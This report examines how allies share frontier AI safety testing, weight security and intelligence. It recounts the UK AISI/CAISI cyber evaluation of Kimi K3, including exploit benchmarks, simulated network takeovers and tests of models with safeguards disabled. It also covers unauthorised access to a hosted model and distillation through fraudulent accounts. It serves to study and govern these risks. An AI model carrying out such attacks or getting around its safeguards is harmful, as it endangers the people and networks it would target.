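The participant lists for the second and third exercises do not include the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing.

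The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guidance document, came out in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It tells independent testers how to choose an existing test, get a model's best performance, and check that the automatic grader agrees with human graders. It leaves out the kinds of test that matter most for a dangerous new model: attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, uplift studies and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. The guidance is closest to AISI's lightest level, and because it is public, it helps rivals as much as members. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agents come next.

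Some pairs of allies have agreed to cooperate a little more closely. Australia and Canada will exchange information on risks, methods, tools and test results, and do joint research on reducing the risks of advanced AI, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Canada also signed a $1 million partnership with AISI in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes this as a way to build knowledge in the field. Neither arrangement promises access to an American model, so the partners don't need an American developer's permission.

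### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The most useful allied testing made public in 2026 was of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, about three weeks after Washington lifted the June controls. It gave governments an estimate of the danger while only Moonshot had the weights.

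The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the 41 flaws in Google's browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for each stage it completes, from crashing the program to running code of its choice on the target. The second test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert around 20 hours. The model starts with some access to the network and can process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

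| | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run code of the model's choice | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average point reached on the simulated network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

The 76 per cent figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, had scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on the network. Kimi K3 was thus well behind the leading American models but clearly ahead of any model that people could already download. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

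UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route for an attacker to find. The one complete attack shows that Kimi K3 can take over a small, badly defended network if someone gives it a way in, but it is weak evidence about what the model could do to a well-run bank. The American models were tested with their safeguards off, so for an ordinary customer the gap between them and Kimi K3 is smaller than the table suggests, and Kimi K3 may do better on some requests.

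This kind of cooperation hardly conflicts with restricting the spread of frontier AI. The institutes tested a rival's model, and the scores reveal little about how to build a better one. But for comparison, the institutes needed results from American models tested with their safeguards off. An ally that has lost access to the latest closed models can still test every open one, but after a few months it can no longer tell how far ahead the closed ones are.

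### Advice from the Five Eyes

Governments can also warn one another's citizens about AI without sharing any models. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It warns that frontier models will transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." It recommends cutting unnecessary connections to the internet, installing security updates faster, dealing with unsupported systems, tightening control over who can log in, and rehearsing for a breach.

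The agencies say that these measures are not new. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* points out that the statement cites no secret sources or methods. This makes it safe to publish but limits its use, because companies learn that they should patch quickly but not which of their programs a new model can break into. Two of the six signatories were American officials, from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The statement urged defenders to use AI because attackers were already using it. On the day it was published, defenders in all five countries had no access to Mythos and Fable because of the June order.

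### The autumn dispute over British access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the industry group it had formed around the first Mythos. AISI did not get the model before release, although comparable American organisations did. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason, but said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

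At first this could be seen as one company's decision, since the Cabinet Office replied that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's request to hold back new models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy there. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had launched two days earlier. Stan notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

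The senior official who explained the request said that American systems had to be secured first, that the models came from American companies, and that the government had followed this policy with every new frontier model. AISI's early tests of GPT-6 Astra seem to contradict the last claim, unless the policy only required US agencies to go first and they had already finished with the model when AISI received it. The June executive order had allowed the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners got access, and in August officials met technology companies to settle a review process. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the process would cover only closed models, which AISI cannot test without a developer's help.

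For AISI, testing a model after the Americans can be almost as bad as being left out. Its most thorough tests take several weeks. If they begin only when a 30-day American review ends, the developer must either delay its launch or release the model before AISI has finished. A company in close competition will usually release it. AISI can then test the public version like any other customer, but people will already be using a model with any flaws it finds, and it still needs the developer to turn off the safeguards for testing. If the two governments tested at the same time, American agencies could have the same 30 days to secure their own systems without reducing the time AISI has for testing.

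Some observers doubted that security was the main motive. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argued after the Mythos 5.1 report that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that relies on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The official's emphasis on the companies' nationality fits that account. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought safety in general would suffer, because AISI has more capacity than CAISI. If he is right, a purely American review finds fewer problems in the same number of days, and American users are among those exposed to the problems it misses.

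Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations.

The request lasted less than three weeks after it became public. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the Telegraph's report of 11 October that the White House restored access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to The Straits Times, representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. Britain had a capable institute and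 a minister who could reach the White House; Kenya's institute would have had a harder time regaining access. Nothing in the reports suggests that Britain received a commitment for future models.

Practice since then only partly supports the reversal. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported results from a new simulated network with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled, so OpenAI was clearly cooperating. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the summary of the accompanying paper, does not say whether AISI had the newer model before its release. AISI expected to test other developers' models.

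The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then Mythos 5.1 was already out, but ENISA did not have access to it. An ally testing a model one generation old can still find many of the flaws that attackers will soon be able to find with open models, but it can't influence how the developer releases the newer model.

### What allies can share without the weights

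Safety work falls into four kinds, which differ in what a leak would expose and in what an ally needs in order to use them.

| Kind of work | What a leak could expose | What the ally needs to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Which dangerous abilities a model has; before release, a company's secrets | Only the report |
| Test methods | Ways to draw out dangerous abilities; the answers to the test | Hosted access, ideally with safeguards off |
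| Safeguard designs | What the safeguards look for and what they miss | A model of its own to protect, or hosted access to check someone else's |
| Training methods | Techniques that may also make a model more capable | A model it can train |

Test results are the easiest to share, and the main choice is when to share them. Once a model is released, competitors can measure for themselves most of what a published score would show. A score shared a month earlier may reveal a company's plans, so it is better suited to an exchange between two governments than to a network of ten.

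Testing software can be public, but a set of questions about making a pathogen is itself a hazard. If a benchmark leaks, developers may also train on it, deliberately or not, and later scores then mean little. For this reason, ISED recommends keeping a large part of each test set private. Allies can avoid some of these problems by running their own secret tests on the same model and exchanging only the scores.

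Deciding what to share about safeguard designs is harder. A general description, such as that a classifier reads each answer before the user does, gives an attacker almost nothing, but a list of attacks that still work shows people how to misuse the model until the developer fixes the gaps. The case for sharing with only a small group is strongest for newly discovered vulnerabilities. An allied tester who finds one has to report it to the developer, and another ally's cyber agency may need to know it exists, but neither has to pass on the wording that exploits it.

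Training methods carry the greatest risk of helping a rival build better models because, as Thurnherr notes, research that makes systems safer also makes them more reliable. A method for stopping a model from deceiving its users might work just as well for making it follow a general's orders. Still, a developer can send an ally a written description of such a method without sending a model, and the ally can test it on an open-weight model. But a method that works on an open model may fail on the more capable closed models that governments are worried about.

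Much of that last check can still happen on the developer's machines. A developer can let an ally's researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) over a network connection without releasing the weights. It can also run the researchers' code itself and return the results. But the ally can't freely examine the model's internal workings this way, or be sure that the model it is testing is the one the developer will release. For that, the ally needs either a copy of the weights or its own people in the building where the developer keeps them.

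## Protecting model weights when more partners are involved

Giving an ally its own copy of a model's weights lets it examine the model freely, but also gives thieves a second place to steal the weights from. In a study of weight security, the American research organisation RAND (2024) counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one of Mistral's in early 2024, and neither leak involved a break-in at the developer. Meta had sent LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

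### Which leaks grow with the number of partners

Thieves can steal model weights by breaking into a network or by getting help from an insider. Every extra copy increases both risks, because it adds a network to defend and staff to vet. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services run operations against organisations within their own borders. An allied government might protect a copy from China but take it for itself.

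Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across people, documents and code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valuable training technique can leak through a casual conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and that the risk grows with the number of people who work with it. A stolen model is useful immediately, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Stealing techniques therefore mainly helps rival states and large companies.

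Sharing research with allies raises the risk that training methods will leak only if the allies learn how the developer builds its models. A tester who only tests a finished model learns little about its training, but a researcher who spends a year inside the laboratory could learn a great deal and pass it on, as Soviet spies in the wartime atomic bomb project did.

Someone other than the approved user can get into a hosted account. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a contractor's access, on the day the company began its limited release. Each approved organisation, American or allied, adds some of this risk, but the provider can close the account once it notices the intrusion.

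Distillation depends least on allies, because foreign developers can do it through products on public sale. Anthropic estimated, according to Lawfare, that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If they are right, Moonshot must have used the data very quickly, because Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 came out.

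China rejects the charge, and its embassy called a similar White House memo in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the memo's author, presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios, accepted that such copying does not reproduce a model's full capabilities. Kimi K3's results in the July hacking tests fit that view, since it trailed the best American models by a wide margin.

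Excluding allied testers would do almost nothing to prevent distillation, and allies could help to stop it. The companies distilling models spread their requests over many providers so that no single provider sees the whole campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI want governments and companies to share what they see, including with allied nations.

### Ten custodians, or thirty

The risk of losing model weights rises with the number of custodians, meaning organisations that hold them. Suppose each custodian has a probability *p* of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. Each then has a 1 − *p* chance of keeping them safe, and the chance that all *n* custodians do so is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one loses them is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

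If each custodian independently has a 2 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the yearly risk of at least one theft is 2 per cent with one custodian, 18 per cent with ten and 45 per cent with thirty. These figures are illustrative. Nobody can estimate the real rate from public records, partly because, as RAND notes, the most capable attackers usually go undiscovered for years.

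The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. Custodians buy the same hardware and run much of the same software, so one flaw could expose several of them. A common security standard would make their systems even more alike, but it should also reduce each custodian's separate risk. If *c* is the chance of a shared failure that exposes everyone and *q* is each custodian's separate risk, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)^*n*. The table shows the yearly chance of at least one loss under four sets of invented figures.

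| Assumption | 1 custodian | 10 custodians | 30 custodians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a separate 2% risk | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Each has a 2% risk, half of it from a shared cause | 2% | 11% | 27% |
| A common standard cuts each separate risk to 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 14% |
| The same standard has a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes everyone | 1.5% | 6% | 15% |

In the second row, a shared cause lowers the chance of at least one loss because the losses bunch together in the same years. Bunching matters much less for weights than it would for a power grid, because a second theft of the same file adds little to the first, whereas the whole grid would fail at once. A common standard is therefore worth having even if it introduces a common flaw. But ten custodians under the flawed standard together still run three times the risk of a single custodian with no standard. To bring the total risk for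 ten separate custodians down to 2 per cent, each would need to cut its own risk to about 0.2 per cent.

Attackers also choose their targets. If ten custodians each have a 2 per cent risk, the total risk is 18 per cent. If one of them has a 20 per cent risk instead, the total rises to 33 per cent, so a standard does most good where it improves security at the weakest partner. The storage conditions in the 2025 framework would have set a minimum standard for all 18 close allies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the general case for shared rules, which is that people get around controls through the gaps between national regimes when each country acts alone.

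### Why one loss is enough

The calculation counts the first loss because nobody can reverse it. The United States had this problem with software in the 1990s, when it treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges, but even a conviction would not have recovered the copies already abroad.

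US export controls on encryption software did not cover printed books, so PGP's publishers printed its source code. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The US government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

US export rules on encryption worked better on companies that stood to lose from breaking them. To comply, American browser makers sold foreign customers a version with weak encryption. Web software continued to support that encryption long after the rules had changed, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still exploit it on many websites, including American ones.

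Frontier weights differ from PGP in two ways that help a government limit their spread. PGP ran on a home computer, while a frontier model takes up terabytes and needs expensive chips, so fewer people could use a leaked copy. The weights also lose much of their value within months, so delaying a leak by half a year is useful. Once the weights leak, though, they are as hard to contain as PGP was. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, thinks any one country's restrictions are unlikely to contain models whose weights are already in circulation.

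### Testing without another copy

Hosted access lets more partners use a model without adding custodians of its weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it kept the weights of its unreleased models within OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and gave outsiders access to its most capable models over a network. Ten allied institutes could have joined on those terms, and OpenAI and Microsoft would still have been the only custodians.

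In return, the ally normally reveals its questions to the developer, which is a problem if they come from secret intelligence about weapons. Software can in principle hide the questions. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, demonstrated a method with Anthropic and AISI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the trial was small, using GPT-2, a model from 2019, in place of the frontier model and five rows of a public dataset in place of the confidential test. The secure computation took just over a minute. A later project applied the idea to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google DeepMind staff said that the company could not see the evaluator's prompts. The partners published the method but no score, so outsiders still have little evidence of how well it works for a demanding test.

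Allied testers who need to study a model's internal workings can travel to the developer. This gives more people access without giving anyone else custody of the weights, and the developer can limit what the visitors see. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to protect models from the most capable states, would let only staff with the highest internal clearance enter the secure area without an escort, and even they would need a second person present. A British tester would have to pass the same vetting or accept an escort.

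A third possibility is to send the ally an encrypted copy that only approved chips can open. Gomes favours this kind of hardware protection. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of current commercial AI chips do not promise protection against someone with physical access to them. Until they do, an encrypted copy in an ally's data centre should be included in the calculation like any other copy.

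### How well developers guard their own weights

RAND's 2024 study set out five security levels, based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. Each level describes the strongest attacker a system could probably withstand. The table lists examples of the safeguards each level adds to those of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a safeguard |
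|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An interface that makes copying the weights difficult |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections |

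The SL5 example, from a draft by Thiergart and colleagues, is an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years of work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their group, which has had input from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They doubt that private companies can vet their own staff well enough without government help.

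RAND never meant the levels as a formal standard, and they are already becoming outdated. Its experts rated what criminals could do with the tools available in 2024. A criminal group with a recent AI model may now be able to carry out attacks that used to require a state agency, so a company that met SL3 in 2024 has to do more to meet it today.

Developers say little in public about which security level they have reached. Google DeepMind has said it met SL2. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that companies do not publish their levels and that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, though the speaker expected this to become rarer. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an older blog post, found that only Anthropic had said it aimed to protect weights from states, and doubted that Anthropic was on course to do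 so in time. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the Mythos breach, puts the leading companies at about SL3.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, reached much the same conclusion in October 2026. Butcher quotes him telling The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Irving worked closely with these companies, which makes his opinion more credible, but none of these assessments is a published audit. According to all of them, a determined state could probably steal the models, which the definition of SL3 also implies, but none of them shows that a state has done so.

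### If the developer is the weakest point

Keeping the weights out of London can still reduce the risk of theft even if China can already steal them in California. Suppose the developer has a 20 per cent yearly risk of losing the weights. Sharing them with an ally that has a 2 per cent risk adds 1.6 points, bringing the total to 21.6 per cent. If the developer's own risk were only 2 per cent, the same ally would add just under 2 points. The ally's copy adds a similar amount of risk in both cases, and that addition becomes negligible only when the developer is almost certain to lose the weights anyway.

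The argument is stronger as advice about where to spend effort. If the developer's risk is 20 per cent and each of five allied custodians has a risk of 2 per cent, the combined risk is 28 per cent. Removing all five allies lowers it to 20 per cent, while halving the developer's risk lowers it to 19 per cent and keeps the allies.

The added risk from sharing weights also depends on who is trying to steal them. A developer at SL3 can stop most criminals but not a hostile state. If it gives a copy to an ally at SL2, criminal groups that couldn't steal the weights from the developer can steal them from the ally. The danger of misuse by small groups then rises sharply, even though China's chances of stealing the weights hardly change. An ally that guards its copy better than the developer does adds little risk of theft by either criminals or states. A sensible minimum for any partner who wants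 the weights is therefore to match the developer's security. Since that security is probably not good enough against states, few partners should have the weights at present.

None of this justifies keeping allies out of hosted tests, which create no new copy of the weights. The White House official who defended the September hold on British testing spoke of securing American systems first. That concern is about what testers might learn, so better protection for the weights would not remove it.

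## How the United States shares intelligence and nuclear secrets with close allies

The United States has shared some of its most sensitive secrets with Britain since the early 1940s. The two countries have kept exchanging intercepted communications through several serious quarrels, but their nuclear partnership broke down in 1946 and took twelve years to rebuild. The founding documents of both arrangements are now public, although the current text of the intelligence agreement is still secret.

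### The bargain behind the Five Eyes

Signals intelligence is information gained by intercepting other people's communications. During the Second World War, American and British codebreakers pooled their signals intelligence against Germany and Japan. Britain's overseas territories and Dominions helped collect and decrypt communications, according to the Belfer Center's *Forging a Democratic Decision Advantage*. In March 1946 the two governments made the arrangement permanent in what became the UKUSA agreement. It was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). These five countries are known as the Five Eyes, and their cyber security agencies issued the joint AI warning of June 2026.

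Under the agreement, the partners exchange by default and need a reason to withhold. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), a draft from four months before the signing, lists what each side had to share, including intercepted traffic, foreign communications equipment, the results of codebreaking, translations, and information on how other countries organise their communications. Exchange was to be unrestricted unless one side asked to exclude a piece of work and the other agreed, and the signed text kept that rule. The draft was looser about methods, allowing either side to withhold a technique if its special interests required it. That side still had to notify the other and describe the technique well enough to convey its significance.

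The appendices, which the NSA has released as *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), set out the daily routine. Each side chose the codebreaking work that suited its needs and told the other what it was working on and roughly how many people it had assigned. The two then agreed which duplicated tasks to drop. Each also sent the other copies of its raw intercepts without waiting for a request, though it did not have to reveal where or how it had collected them.

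This division of labour makes the partnership hard to leave. If GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, leaves a target to the NSA and the NSA then stops sharing, GCHQ has nobody working on that target. The same is true in reverse. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) quotes a senior British official as saying that readers in London and Washington seldom know which country produced a report. The 1945 draft would have let either side end the whole agreement at any time by giving notice, and neither has ended it in eighty years.

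The two governments shared intelligence generously but strictly limited who could see it. People could see it only if they needed it for their work and had been briefed on its source, a step the regulations call "indoctrination". Most also had to pass special security enquiries. Each government kept a complete list of its indoctrinated people and told the other roughly how many there were in each department. Nobody could pass the material to any person or office that might use it for commercial gain. Indoctrinated people had to stay silent about a secret even if a newspaper printed it.

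### One report, from an American station to a refusal in Washington

If an American station intercepts an encrypted message about a shipment of missiles, a copy of the raw intercept routinely goes to GCHQ under the 1946 rules. Once the NSA has broken the cipher, the text becomes top secret and every page carries a code word, which in 1946 was CREAM. Intelligence drawn only from the pattern of messages, such as who was calling whom, was classified secret and carried the word IVORY.

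American analysts have to decide which foreigners may read each report. One marking releases it to all five partners, while another, NOFORN, keeps it from every foreign national. Byman interviewed more than 35 current and former officials and experts and found that American agencies often default to NOFORN even when a report reveals nothing about a sensitive source. Officers face harsh penalties for releasing too much, so NOFORN is safer for their careers.

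In this case the analyst releases the report to the Five Eyes. A British official reads it, sees that the missiles could threaten German soldiers, and wants to warn Berlin. Germany is an American ally but not a Five Eyes member, so originator control applies. Under this rule, whoever supplied a secret decides who else may receive it. The rule's wording is rarely public. *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (Privacy International, 2018) describes two versions of it in a 1961 security agreement between the United States and Britain, which Privacy International obtained through a lawsuit. The receiving government needs the sender's approval before it tells a third government. It must also protect the information about as well as the sender does and use it only for the purpose it was given for.

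GCHQ therefore asks the NSA. NSA officials consider whether a German reader could guess that the Americans have broken the cipher, and whether the report would be safe in Berlin, and they refuse. Britain can't avoid the refusal by sending a paraphrase. It can ask for a version that hides the source, much as the 1946 regulations let commanders warn an officer who wasn't cleared to see the intelligence if they removed the names, times and positions that would reveal the source. Or it can try to learn the same fact from its own agents, and then share it freely.

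A government that shares intelligence cannot see what its partner does with it. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar. Canada produced inaccurate intelligence about him that reached the United States, and American officials detained him for 12 days and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. Partners follow the rules mainly because a government caught breaking them may not receive the next report. Originator control can also weaken domestic oversight, because some governments treat their own oversight bodies as third parties and keep shared intelligence from them.

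### How the partners limit sharing when they disagree

In 1985, New Zealand's government, which had banned nuclear weapons from the country's ports, turned away an American destroyer because Washington would not say whether the ship carried any. The United States responded by suspending its defence commitments to New Zealand. High-level visits and high-level intelligence exchanges stopped, according to FIIA's *Transatlantic intelligence ties remain strong*, but the agencies went on discussing targets and sharing reports. New Zealand lost standing and some access but stayed in the intelligence-sharing arrangement. It was still useful to its partners because it could intercept communications from parts of the Pacific that they covered less well.

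More recently, the United States has also limited sharing on particular subjects. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, ordered agencies to mark all information about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks NOFORN, which barred them from sharing it with the other four Five Eyes partners. Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025), relaying a CBS report, says the order did not cover operational military intelligence.

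Allies have withheld material too. Bertrand (2025), in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, reported that Britain had stopped passing on intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered the American strikes on them illegal. According to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025), Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to target the boats, an example of the purpose rule. Most of these reports rely on unnamed sources. The evidence that the Dutch have withheld intelligence is firmer, because the heads of their two intelligence services spoke publicly. Himes and Castro (2025), two members of the US House intelligence committee, quote one of the heads as saying, "Sometimes we don't share things anymore."

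The daily exchange of intelligence continued despite this. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) sharply criticizes American reliability but finds that working-level cooperation within the Five Eyes appears to persist. The partners can disagree about boats and still share what they know about Russian submarines because officers mark each report separately. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models had no equivalent markings.

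Shared computer systems may make such partial limits harder to apply. In briefings in April 2026, New Zealand defence officials warned that their country would be shut out of future Five Eyes information sharing unless it helped build Project Arcadia, an American-led military data system. News Wire's *NZ warned it would be cut off from Five Eyes without Arcadia* (2026) describes the briefings. The officials were arguing for joining, so they had reason to stress the risks of staying out. If they were right, a country that declined to join one system could lose far more than New Zealand did in 1985.

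Canada's position also became less certain in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Slap in the Face'* (2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a classified memo limiting defence engagement with Canada. The Pentagon complained about Canada's military spending and its review of its order for F-35 fighters, according to Euronews' *Pentagon accuses Canada of failing as a credible defence partner* (2026). Whether the memo affects signals intelligence is not publicly known.

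### Nuclear secrets from 1943 to 1958

Britain began serious work on an atomic bomb before the United States. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade Washington to start a full programme. In 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec to pool the work, and that neither country would use the bomb or tell anyone else about it without the other's consent. British scientists moved to the United States, about twenty of them to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. In 1944 the two leaders initialled a note providing for full collaboration after the war. Both agreements were secret, and few members of Congress knew about them.

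Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist on the British team, had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. At Los Alamos he worked on the plutonium bomb, and in 1945 he gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of it. The Americans had relied on British vetting, and Britain's security service had cleared Fuchs despite holding an old report that he was a communist. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American design.

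Fuchs's spying is the strongest historical argument against letting an ally's researchers into a secret laboratory, but two Americans at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also spied for the Soviet Union. Without the British team, the Soviets would still have had sources there, though they would have learned less, and probably later.

In August 1946 the United States ended the partnership by law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that made it. It also restricted all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, no matter who had discovered it, unless the commission cleared it for publication. The law called this information restricted data and made no exception for allies. Anyone who shared it to give "any foreign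 nation" an advantage faced up to 20 years in prison, and anyone who shared it intending to injure the United States could be executed.

The cut-off caused a serious rift, because Britain and Canada had contributed both technology and people to the wartime project. Brien McMahon, the senator behind the Act, later said that it would have looked different if Congress had known about the wartime agreements. A spy case may also help explain the cut-off. In March 1946, while Congress was debating the bill, police in London arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given the Soviets information from the Canadian part of the project, and his case strengthened the supporters of secrecy. The Fuchs case came too late to be a cause, since he did not confess until January 1950.

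British scientists could still use what they had learned before the Act. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design of a British plutonium bomb, and Fuchs helped with it before his arrest. Britain tested the bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

Congress relaxed the law in stages. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed some restricted data to go to other countries if the president made a formal determination and a congressional committee was told. A 1954 act made it possible to sign an agreement with Britain the next year on sharing information for mutual defence. The decisive change came in July 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957 and Britain tested a powerful hydrogen bomb a month later. Congress allowed the exchange of weapon designs, but only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own, a condition that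 only Britain met.

The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the day after the new law took effect. The treaty, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), leaves each government considerable discretion. A government shares only if it decides that doing so will help its own defence and will not create an unreasonable risk. It may share weapon information when it judges that the other side needs it to improve its weapon designs. It can specify which categories of people may see the material, and the recipient may not let its security standards fall below those of 1958. The recipient may not pass information to a third country without the sender's permission, unless the sender has already given that country the same information.

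The United States also agreed to sell Britain a complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with fuel for ten years, but neither side would transfer finished weapons. In May 1959, the prime minister announced a further agreement that extended the exchange to weapon components and nuclear materials (Hansard, 1959). The partnership continues, and IPFM's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* (2024) compiles amendments up to July 2024.

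### Would Britain have built a bomb anyway?

The dates give some support to reading this history as a warning that an ally shut out of a technology will build its own. British ministers formally decided to develop a bomb in January 1947, five months after the American law. When they debated a uranium enrichment plant in October 1946, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, reportedly argued that no future foreign secretary should be talked to by an American secretary of state the way he had just been.

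British decisions before the Act suggest that Britain might have sought its own bomb even if the United States had kept sharing nuclear secrets. The British government announced an atomic research centre in October 1945 and approved a reactor to make plutonium that December. At the time, the obvious use for large amounts of plutonium was a bomb. British leaders also had motives that American sharing would not have removed. They thought a great power needed the bomb, and they remembered that the United States had withdrawn from European affairs after the First World War.

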